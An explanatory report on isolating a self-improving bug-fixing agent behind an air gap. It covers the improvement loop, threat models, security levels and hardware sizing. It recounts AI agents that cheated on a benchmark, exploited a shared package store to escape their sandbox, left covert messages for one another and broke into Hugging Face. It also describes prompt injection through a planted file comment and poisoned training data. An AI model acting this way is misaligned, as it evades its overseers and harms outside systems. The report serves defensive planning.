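# Running a self-improving AI system on an air-gapped machine: what isolation prevents and what remains possible

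## What an air gap is and what a self-improving system changes

An air gap means that a computer has no physical connection to outside networks and that data crosses only when a person deliberately moves it. Militaries, intelligence agencies, stock exchanges and operators of industrial plants use air gaps to protect systems that nobody outside should be able to reach. A self-improving AI system is a program, built around a trained model, that changes its own code, training data or model, tests the result and keeps what works. Developers usually build such systems on connected machines, where the system can call models that other companies host, download software and search the web.

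Behind an air gap, the same system has only what its operators loaded beforehand and what it can make for itself. How far it gets depends on what the air gap cuts off and which parts of itself the system can change. The example throughout is a single server in a locked room, with eight accelerators (the chips, usually graphics processors, that do a model's arithmetic). It holds a language model, a company's software repositories and an agent (a program that lets the model take actions such as editing files and running commands). The agent's job is to fix bugs.

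### The air gap and two weaker arrangements

The usual definition of an air gap goes back to *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007). It describes an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and where any logical connection "is not automated", so data moves only by hand and under human control. Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. The US Committee on National Security Systems repeats the wording in its glossary (CNSS, 2015), which applies to government bodies and contractors that handle classified information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, draws on the committee's terms for NIST's *Glossary*, but warns readers not to treat its entries in general as official or preferred definitions.

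The definition concerns an interface between two systems, so a machine is air-gapped only relative to another system. The server could be cabled to a backup machine in the same room while an air gap separates both from the building's network. The definition also allows transfers. A technician can carry in a disk of new software every quarter without breaking the air gap, but a script that fetches the same software every night would eliminate it.

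The definition fails to mention radio. When an industry forum that sets rules for web security certificates discussed adopting the wording, one proposal was to add "or wirelessly" after "physically". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, wanted a stricter standard, under which nobody should be able to overcome the separation without physical tampering that leaves visible evidence, such as an unexpected cable. A wireless card disabled in software fails that standard because software can enable it again, so the safe choice is to remove the card from the server.

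A one-way link physically connects two machines and transfers data without a person's involvement. It relies on a data diode, which NIST's *Data Diode* defines as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. If the diode points inward, harmful files can reach the server with nobody watching, although the server cannot send anything back. If the diode points outward, results can leave automatically and nothing can come in over the link. Neither arrangement is an air gap by Shirey's definition.

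A restricted sandbox is weaker still, because it separates by software alone. NIST's *Sandbox* describes a controlled environment that keeps a program away from every system resource except those it is authorized to use. An operator can put an agent in a sandbox that blocks internet access while the underlying machine stays online. The agent then shares a processor, an operating system and often services, such as an internal store of software packages, with connected programs. A mistake in the sandbox's rules or a flaw in one of those services can give the agent a route to the internet. On the air-gapped server, the same mistake might let the agent reach files it should not see, but it would not give the agent internet access. Sandboxes therefore remain useful behind an air gap, for instance to keep the agent away from the tests that grade it.

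### One turn of the improvement loop

The agent on the server has two main parts, the base model and the harness. The base model is the trained model that the operators loaded, before any local change. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it does. The harness is the program around the model, and consists of its instructions, its tools, its memory, and the control loop that determines when to call the model again and when to stop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole agent at step *t* as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ_t is the weights and Σ_t is the harness, which the paper calls a scaffold. The pair excludes anything the agent keeps only for one task, such as a plan or a half-finished patch. If an agent corrects its patch after reading an error message, the patch improves, but the agent starts the next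 task with the same weights and harness.

Suppose that the agent attempts to fix 100 old bugs from the company's repositories. A verifier, a program that checks answers mechanically, judges each attempt. Here it is a test suite that the agent cannot see. The agent repairs 41 bugs. The harness then passes the transcripts of the 59 failures to the model with a prompt to identify a common cause. According to the model's output, in 20 of them the agent edited a file and submitted it without running the repository's existing tests. The model proposes changing the harness to run those tests after every file change and put the first error message into the model's next prompt.

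The system applies this edit to a copy of the harness and runs the copy on the same 100 bugs with the same time limit. The copy repairs 49. The eight extra repairs could be luck, so both versions are also tested on a held-out test set, which contains bugs that the system never sees and that the operators use only to judge changes. If the copy still does better, it replaces the original; otherwise, the system deletes it. The next turn begins from the version that remains. This cycle of proposing a change, testing it and keeping or discarding it is called the improvement loop.

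Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the cycle in one line:

X^(k+1) = I^(k)(X^(k); Φ^(k))

X is what is being changed, in this example the harness. Φ is the feedback, here the transcripts and test results. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. On the server, the improver is the model plus the code that prompts for causes, makes the copy and compares the scores. It has its own index, *k*, because it can also differ from one turn to the next. Every term in the equation can be on one machine.

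The harness is one of four things the loop could have changed to fix the same bad habit. Harness edits take little work, since a new version is just a few changed text files, and they can matter a good deal. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent with an open-ended goal and no benchmark feedback rewrote its harness while its weights stayed fixed. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 65.2% to 73.2%, but its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 82.0% to 77.2%. This result concerns harness edits rather than isolation, but it shows that an operator who measures only the skill the loop is trying to raise may miss a decline in another.

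The loop could instead change the training data. It could collect transcripts in which the agent ran the tests and the verifier accepted the patch, and use them as examples of good practice. New data has no effect until the model is trained on it. Training can adjust all the model's weights or only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed base model. LoRA, a widely used method, keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 16, training sets about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An operator can undo the change by removing the adapter.

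The remaining target is the code that trains or serves the model. Serving means loading the weights onto the accelerators and answering the agent's requests. If faster serving code doubles the number of attempts the server can run overnight, every later turn of the loop can test twice as much, even though the model is no better at finding bugs.

Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower and more resource-intensive but more stable, with effects across many tasks. The difference in resources is greater than usual on a single server, because a training run takes up accelerators that the agent could be using to work on bugs.

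### When self-improvement counts as recursive

Any of these changes can leave the company with a better bug-fixer. Many researchers call such a loop recursive self-improvement, but in the strict sense, the changes that the system inherits must also make its later improvements better. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) tests whether a new version can achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than the version that produced it, or a greater improvement with the same resources. If the old agent needed 40 hours on the server to find a change that let it fix five more bugs, the new one must find a comparable change in fewer than 40 hours, or a better one in the same time.

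The example edit might pass, because an agent that now runs tests after every change will presumably also make fewer mistakes when it edits its own harness. But the code that compares scores and picks the winner hasn't changed, which is common even in ambitious systems. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of self-modified agents and lets promising ones branch further. The survey notes that self-modifying agents may still depend on a fixed procedure for generating and judging the modifications.

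Rising scores do not establish that a system is getting better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows why with a small example. Suppose two systems, A and B, both score zero, and any improver would raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8 because B is easier to improve. If an early improver worked on A and a later one on B, the later one would look far better, although the two are equally good. Gains can also shrink as a system nears the maximum score on its benchmark, even while the improver gets better. The remedy is a swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what each produces.

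Hardly anyone has run that test. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies with working improvement loops, found by searching titles and abstracts for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, usually favoring the new method, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget. Chen and colleagues did not count a missing comparison as a failed one, so some of the other 22 systems may well be recursive, although their published evidence does not establish it.

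A system described as self-improving may not end up better than it started. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested four agent systems on 20 scientific research tasks, comparing 24 evolved versions with their starting points. Overall changes ranged from a loss of 3.34% to a gain of 2.62%, and half of the versions came out worse. All six evolved versions of EvoScientist improved, while all six of SIA-H declined. Every version did worse than its starting point on at least 8 of the 20 tasks.

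A non-recursive loop, in which the improver itself never changes, can still produce repeatable gains, and that may be enough for a company that wants its bugs fixed. But nobody planning an isolated server should assume that its progress will speed up.

### Isolation and self-modification are separate choices

Whether an AI system is isolated and whether it can modify itself are separate questions. Among connected systems, a hosted chatbot with fixed weights is static, while a research agent that rewrites its harness while calling a commercial model is self-modifying. An air-gapped system can also be either.

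In May 2024 Microsoft put a static model, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, onto a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the work took 18 months and that about 10,000 people could in theory get access, so the air gap enclosed a whole government network and many potential users. The model could read files but did not learn from them, because William Chappell, the Microsoft technology officer in charge, wanted to keep it "clean" and feared that it might learn from users' questions "and then somehow reveal that information". An air gap can't prevent that kind of leak between two users who are both inside it. Chappell's concern would apply to any isolated system whose users aren't allowed to see all of one another's data, but not to the bug-fixing server if everyone with access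 may read every repository.

Two years later Palantir, a US data-analysis company, and the chipmaker NVIDIA began to offer the opposite. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reported in June that US agencies would be able to run NVIDIA's Nemotron models on isolated infrastructure, train them on their own data, keep the resulting weights, and continue refining the models with new data and feedback from live operations. This is possible because NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron models openly. A customer cannot retrain a model whose weights stay with the supplier. Mitchell relays the companies' description of the product and gives no measurements of how much the models improve. Refining a model inside an agency's systems also does not make it a self-improving system if staff choose the data and decide when to train. The offering shows that suppliers now market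 training behind an air gap, but it does not show whether a system can run the whole loop there by itself.

### What the missing network takes away

The loop on the server needs a model to propose changes, tasks to try them on, a verifier to score them, and storage for the versions it keeps. All of these are still available behind an air gap if the operators have loaded them. But the air gap cuts off the outside help that a connected system can draw on at any time.

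| What the missing network removes | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|
| Hosted models, including stronger ones that could propose or review changes | The base model, its weights, and any adapters trained on the server |
| Package downloads | Installed software, packages copied in beforehand, and tools that the agent writes itself |
| Web data, such as search results and new documentation | The repositories and documents on disk, and training data that the system makes from its own work |
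| Outside graders, such as hosted judge models | Local verifiers, the held-out test set, and people in the room |
| Remote support | Staff on site, local logs, and saved earlier versions |

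## Deciding whether the system needs an air gap

An air gap is expensive, takes staff time and makes work less convenient, so the company with the bug-fixing server should first decide which threats it is worried about. The company's code could leak, someone could steal the model, an outsider could tamper with the system, or the system itself could attack computers elsewhere. An air gap helps against all of these, but more against some than others, and sometimes a cheaper arrangement provides most of the protection.

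### Leaks, theft and tampering

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, on grounds of confidentiality. It mainly objects to cloud models, because their providers can see every query, and cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. It also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text a model will read. For example, a comment in one of the company's files could tell the agent to post the whole repository to a web address.

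The company can avoid using the provider without an air gap by running an open model on its own connected server. An air gap also protects against the planted comment, because the agent has no connection over which to send the code. It also stops a hacker from copying the repositories over the internet.

Training on confidential code creates another way for it to leak, because the new weights may contain pieces of it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) notes that operators can find it hard to prove that a model has not memorized sensitive information. An adapter trained on the repositories therefore needs the same protection as the repositories, since a technician who moves it to a connected machine may also be moving code.

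Guo and Tomlinson's analysis for NIST, released for public comment in July 2026 as draft SP 800-239, contains no rule on when to use an air gap. It mentions air-gapping once, in a passage on privacy law and other regulation, which lists "sometimes physical air-gapping" with encryption, access management and monitoring as ways to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. The reference design is a connected data center with a zone that faces outside networks, though Guo and Tomlinson add that some high-security sites can limit the rate of traffic in and out.

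Protecting a model's weights from theft has no value once the developer has published them, as RAND, a US research organization, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). If the server runs an open model, a thief gains only what the company has added to it, namely the adapters, any retrained weights and the harness. An air gap prevents a thief from copying these over a network, but not onto a disk. An adapter can fit on a thumb drive, so it is easier to remove unnoticed than a frontier model, which takes up terabytes.

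An air gap will not help much if the company's main worry is that a competitor will learn how its system improved. RAND observes that a model's architecture can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and so can a good harness edit. The edit that raised the example agent's score was simply to run a repository's tests after every file change. RAND later counted algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, among the most strategically valuable assets in the field.

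An air gap prevents anyone from logging in remotely to alter the weights or the tests. It also ends automatic downloads, which can bring in malicious code. Guo and Tomlinson describe a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, in which a malicious package called torchtriton posed as a component PyTorch needs. A server that fetched new versions every night could have installed it. Operators who import software once a quarter would probably have heard about the attack before their next import, unless they had made their copy while the malicious package was available. An air gap therefore makes a malicious import less likely, mostly because it makes all imports rarer.

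### A system that attacks outside computers

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a restricted sandbox and into other companies' computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were taking cybersecurity tests without internet access. They could, but only from an internal package store, install software. Other workloads shared the store, and it could reach the internet to fetch packages. The agents exploited flaws in the store, left one another messages there and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for material about the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

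Nobody had directed the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents already had the correct answer through simpler cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

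The bug-fixing server shares several of these conditions. Its agent tries to satisfy a verifier and may be unable to fix some of the bugs. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, and an improvement loop that selects only for high scores could do the same. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more, when OpenAI ran them with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. A system that rewrites its own harness could delete such instructions, so its operators cannot rely on them.

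An air gap would have prevented only part of this. If the package store had held a fixed set of packages and had no outside connection, agents that broke into it could not have reached Hugging Face, but they could still have used it as a message board. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an air gap around OpenAI's whole research network would not have prevented that. On the bug-fixing server, the equivalent danger is that the agent breaks into the area that holds the hidden tests.

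Security firms quickly called for stronger isolation. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach (2026), "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said testers should "definitely" consider an air gap. Both work for companies that sell security, but Stella Biderman of the AI research group EleutherAI also called for air-gapped networks. ZURB's *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face* quotes Biderman's prediction that companies won't pay for them "until they're forced to".

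Others attributed the incident to ordinary bad security. Experts told The Verge that it was fairly mundane as cyberattacks go. One said that a competent human tester could have done all of it, and that the new element was an agent that kept going when it met a barrier. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs the firm Above Security, blamed "preventable security mistakes" for AI break-ins reported that summer. On this view, OpenAI needed better segregation rather than an air gap, since an untrusted program should never share a service that has internet access.

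Both camps accept that the agents found a path to the internet. They disagree about whether a careful operator can find and close every such path in software. OpenAI's failure to keep the agents offline favors the air gap. It had tested its sandbox, and after the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, it also blocked one known route and rebuilt the package store. Yet by its own timeline, the agents were back online the day the rebuilt store was ready. Better monitoring might have been enough, however, if somebody had acted on the alert. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, and the company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. For a server that doesn't need the internet, an air gap is simpler and more dependable. OpenAI, which does need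 connected systems, chose more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and much more monitoring.

Another objection is that isolated tests may understate what a model can do. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI testing firm Irregular, says in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat. Lahav and others think this may mean giving some models controlled internet access. Irregular is not neutral, because its own misconfigurations had let models onto the internet during some evaluations. His argument is still fair when the goal is to measure how dangerous a model is, but it matters little to a company that only wants its bugs fixed.

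### What an air gap leaves open

Anyone with a key to the room can copy the repositories to a disk. RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about how many people a developer should allow to access its weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. A company with one server can easily stay below that, but those few people will probably have broad powers over the machine. Guo and Tomlinson also class AI agents as "insiders" because they act autonomously. An air gap does not restrain an agent that is already behind it, so the sandbox, file permissions and monitoring have to.

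Imports are the next weak point. An attacker could plant a few examples in a training set that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, without using any malicious software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires operators to hold and screen all outside data before it enters, but states that the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The problem could be worse in a self-improving system, because a poisoned base model that writes its successor's training data may pass on the flaw. Going back to an earlier adapter would still leave operators with the same base model.

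An air-gapped agent can also cause harm through the people who use its results. The agent cannot reach the company's website, but a programmer can carry out one of its patches and merge it, and the patch then runs on connected machines that serve customers. If the patch contains a security hole, the air gap has only delayed the harm. Viggh and Tsagaratos worry that hidden biases in cloud models could influence reports and executive decisions, and an air gap would not remove such a bias from a downloaded model. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a human give final approval to critical actions, such as putting a new model into production. Approval helps only if the reviewer keeps reading closely, which is hard after several months of good patches.

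### RAND's five security levels

How much security the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
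| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, with logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Dedicated devices for weights, and access only through a restricted software interface |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage for weights, with hardware limits on output |
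| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

Only SL5, RAND's highest security level, includes complete network isolation. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it, so an air gap alone is not enough to reach SL5. RAND also warns that extra spending on one kind of defense does not make up for a hole in another. For example, an air-gapped server in an unlocked office would fail SL2, which calls for guarded premises.

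RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts broadly agreed about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued most about measures that would slow research or make collaboration harder.

RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights. They exclude sabotage and do not measure how well an operator can contain a model that attacks other computers. So a company whose weights are worth little to a thief could sensibly stay at a low level and still want an air gap because its agent can hack other computers.

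### Isolated designs, with and without self-modification

Most high-security designs assume that software changes slowly and under supervision, but Thiergart and colleagues try to accommodate an AI system that does research on AI. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together AI companies, security specialists and data center operators, published version 0.1 of their standard as a preliminary draft in March 2026. They name an AI lab approaching fully automated research as a primary use case, and they assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

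The draft's outer layer is an air-gapped network, which can join several buildings through encrypted links but has no connection to any external network. The protected models are kept inside it in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated further. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training and fine-tuning, happens in these enclaves. They run only tested, cryptographically signed software, and nobody may write and run code in them interactively. Experiments that AI models design and carry out run outside the enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges, where code can run without a full human review.

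The separation would let the bug-fixing system change some parts of itself more freely than others. A new version of the harness could run in a confined machine and send its requests to the model in the enclave, so the system could try dozens of versions overnight. A faster version of the serving code would need testing and a signature before its first run with the protected model, because it would work directly with the weights. Training an adapter presumably falls between the two. An approved training program could run repeatedly on new data, but any change to the program would need a new signature.

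To send less data out of an enclave, Thiergart and colleagues also suggest having the strongest model write only a high-level plan and having less capable models outside carry out the experiment. This protects the strongest model, but the less capable models execute the experiment less well.

A single server is a poor fit because the draft calls for enclaves that are both physically and logically separate. The company could put a second, cheaper machine in the same room for experiments, or it could use virtual machines on the one server and accept weaker separation. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a kind of insider threat, but version 0.1 leaves measures specific to such a model to later revisions. Four months after the draft was published, the OpenAI agents showed how important those measures are.

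RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) takes a different approach. It proposes SL5 facilities that run trained models for national security and emergency response. These facilities rely on strict partitioning, data diodes and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified. Because of the diodes, they are not strictly air-gapped. RAND lists "fixed software" among the operational constraints, which in effect rules out self-modification. An agent that rewrote the serving code would violate this constraint, and any proof about the old code would not apply to the new code.

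Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, had already made similar choices in March. Their design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and few people on site, and it tolerates delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". This directly challenges the idea of a secure research network in which AI models can run code they have just written. Two years after calling SL5 impossible, RAND says that operators can build its inference centers today with proven technology. SL5 has therefore become feasible only for a model that does not change. SL5 Task Force is more pessimistic about models that do change. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it expects that on the default path AI companies will automate AI research before they reach SL5.

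Developers' policies have also tied security to what a model can do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* set capability levels with matching safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review, and moves its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix.

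At OpenAI, the relevant threshold in 2026 concerned hacking. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, at which misuse could cause severe real-world harm. OpenAI gave this, the breach and its progress in internal research as reasons to strengthen containment throughout training. These policies do not bind a company that downloads an open model, but a base model that is good at breaking into computers still needs stronger isolation, however slowly it improves itself. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

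### The costs of isolation

Stronger isolation slows research. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" from its new safeguards, which fall well short of an air gap, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The SL5 draft requires large amounts of data to be moved between enclaves on encrypted disks, which may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

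Few of these drawbacks apply to a single server that holds the model, the tools and the tests. The company mainly loses the ability to fix problems quickly. When the agent needs a package that nobody loaded, a connected system can download it in seconds, while an isolated one may wait days for someone to fetch it, check it and carry it in. Stocking the machine carefully in advance makes such waits rarer, but it doesn't help if the work depends on fresh information, such as bug reports that customers send every hour.

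Staffing is a heavier burden than it looks. Thiergart and colleagues call for two authorized people to be present at all times in protected rooms, and an escort for every other visitor. RAND's SL5 would bar staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical failure. The company can skip most of these measures, but somebody still has to prepare the disks, read the logs and replace broken parts without remote help. If only one employee knows how, that person is a bottleneck and the greatest insider risk.

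Isolated machines also tend to run old software. RAND gives examples of attacks on connected systems that were slow to update. The SamSam ransomware used flaws identified in 2010–2012 to attack systems between 2015 and 2018, and the LastPass breach began with a flaw that had had a patch for more than two years. An air gap keeps remote attackers from reaching an unpatched server. That is enough if the server runs a static model with no tools, but it helps much less if the server runs an agent that can execute commands. Axios reports that on July 19 OpenAI's agents took control of a machine underneath their test environment through a recently disclosed flaw in Linux. A server patched every quarter will usually have some flaws like this, and its own agent is the most likely to exploit them. Security patches should therefore be installed on a faster schedule than new models or tools.

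An air gap may also reduce outside scrutiny. Fortune (2026) notes that the public knows about the July incident only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, and that no existing policy on frontier AI risks would have required it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. If the agents had been behind an air gap, no outside victim could have reported them, and whatever they did to OpenAI's own systems might have stayed secret.

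Outsiders can still visit an air-gapped machine. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that three researchers from the testing organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises to study what had happened. An operator can invite an auditor into a locked room just as easily, and a network connection adds no useful scrutiny if no one monitors the server. The main difficulty is that the operator decides whether to invite anyone.

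### Choosing by threat

| Main fear | When a cheaper arrangement may do | When an air gap is worth its cost | Still needed behind the air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential data leaks | The only worry is a cloud provider, so an open model on the company's own server is enough | Law or contract demands isolation, or the agent reads text from people the company doesn't trust | Checks on everything that leaves, including adapters |
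| Someone steals the weights | The base model is public and the local additions have little value | The weights are secret and a capable attacker wants them | Locked storage and a two-person rule for copying |
| An outsider tampers with the system | Fixed software versions and an outward data diode keep intruders out | Sabotaged patches would do serious damage | Screening of imports and prompt security patches |
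| The system attacks outside computers | The model has little hacking ability and its sandbox shares no connected service | The model can find and exploit flaws, or might learn to | A sandbox, monitoring and hidden tests |
| Insiders, or people who trust bad output | Access limits and careful review address the problem directly | Never for this reason alone | Access limits and careful review |

The strongest reason to isolate the bug-fixing server is the agent itself. It runs code, works persistently toward a score and may become better at finding flaws in software, since the company is training it to do something similar. Protecting the repositories is a secondary benefit, and preventing theft of the weights is the weakest reason if the base model is public. The agent can do its job from files on a disk, so an air gap is a reasonable choice if the company can spare the staff to maintain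 it and will review the agent's patches as carefully as it would a stranger's.

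## Sizing and stocking the machine before it is closed

After the company disconnects the server, every improvement has to come from hardware and files already in the room. Guo and Tomlinson observe that storage in an AI data center often gets data from external systems, for example when a model looks something up in a live database. The bug-fixing server can't do that, so the company has to work out in advance how much computing the server can do, how large a model it can train and what its disks should hold.

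The calculations here assume a DGX H100, an NVIDIA server with eight H100 accelerators, each with 80 GB of memory. It also has two 56-core processors, 2 TB of system memory and about 31 TB of disk space for data. Newer accelerators are faster and have more memory, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

### A year of computing

NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 16-bit precision, the usual precision for training. A footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet adds that the figure is half as high without sparsity, a shortcut that skips weights equal to zero. Ordinary training can't use the shortcut, so a realistic peak is about 10^15 operations per second. Accelerators also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If they average 40% of their peak, a reasonable planning figure, then in the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds of a year the server performs

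8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model computes its output and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. If the server did nothing else for a year, its 10^23 operations could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens.

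That is too little to build a competitive base model. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which would take this server seven years. But the server has plenty of capacity to fine-tune an existing model. Suppose the agent has produced 10,000 successful transcripts of 30,000 tokens each. Training a 27-billion-parameter model once on all 300 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^19 operations, or just over four hours. Producing the transcripts will probably take longer than training on them.

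### How large a model fits

Memory sets a separate limit. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on dividing training among many accelerators, itemizes what a training program stores for each parameter when it uses Adam, a standard training algorithm:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to change the parameter
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam uses to choose the size of each change

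The total is 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count. Eight accelerators with 80 GB each have 640 GB, enough for 40 billion parameters if the training software divides the stored numbers among them. If each accelerator kept a complete copy, the limit would be 5 billion. Some programs store gradients at 4 bytes instead of 2, which raises the total to 18 bytes and lowers the 40 billion limit to about 36 billion.

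Neither count includes activations, the intermediate results the program keeps while computing the gradients. These take more memory when the training examples are longer or the program processes more of them at once. *ChunkFT* (2026) measured memory use for Llama 2-7B, an older 7-billion-parameter model, on a set of yes-or-no questions. Training an adapter took 14 GB with one example at a time and 65 GB with 64 at a time. Ordinary full training ran out of memory even with one. An agent's transcripts are much longer than yes-or-no questions, so one transcript may need as much memory as many of those examples.

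Adapters raise the limit because the base model's parameters stay fixed and need no gradients, higher-precision copies or running averages. Storing the fixed parameters at lower precision raises it further. The model-hosting company FriendliAI lists file sizes for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. An 8-bit version is 30 GB, 55% of the 16-bit size, and two 4-bit versions are 18 and 19 GB. The 4-bit files are more than a quarter of the 16-bit size partly because some layers stay at 16 bits.

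| Method | Bytes per parameter | Largest model in 640 GB, before activations |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 16 to 18 | 36 to 40 billion parameters |
| Adapter on a 16-bit base model | About 2 | About 320 billion |
| Adapter on an 8-bit base model | About 1.1 | About 570 billion |
| Adapter on a 4-bit base model | About 0.7 | About 940 billion |

The last three limits leave out the adapter and activations, so the practical limits are well below them. Lower precision also introduces rounding errors. FriendliAI measured an average error of 2.6% in the 8-bit weights and 10% to 12% in the 4-bit ones, though the effect on the model's answers can be much smaller. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8* describes the 8-bit model's performance as nearly identical to the original's. The company should still run its tests on the exact version that the agent will use, since a model may fix a bug at 16 bits but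 fail to fix it at 4.

A program can fully train a larger model if it keeps some of its data outside the accelerators' memory. *SlideDP* (2026) describes a way to hold the data that training needs for each parameter in ordinary system memory and move it to the accelerators as needed. The server's 2 TB could in principle hold the precise copies and running averages for about 160 billion parameters, though moving the data takes time. *ChunkFT* instead divides the model into chunks and stores gradients and running averages only for the chunk being updated. When the program processed one example at a time, training the 7-billion-parameter model this way took about as little memory as training an adapter.

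A 27-billion-parameter model needs none of these tricks. Full training takes 432 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which leaves 208 GB for activations.

### Sharing the accelerators

Those 208 GB are available only if the agent stops working. Full training uses all eight accelerators, while training an adapter might need two or three and leave the others free to run the agent. If the company gives training a quarter of the accelerators' time, the yearly budget falls to 2.5 × 10^22 operations, or about 150 billion tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model. That is still far more text than the agent's useful transcripts will contain, so the company can spend most of the accelerators' time on attempts and tests.

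Running the agent also takes more memory than the size of the weights suggests. While a model generates text, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token. The published design of Qwen3.8-27B allows an estimate. According to Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, the model has 64 layers. In 16 of them the cache grows with the text, by 4 × 256 numbers for "keys" and as many for "values" per token. At 2 bytes per number, the cache grows by

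16 × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token.

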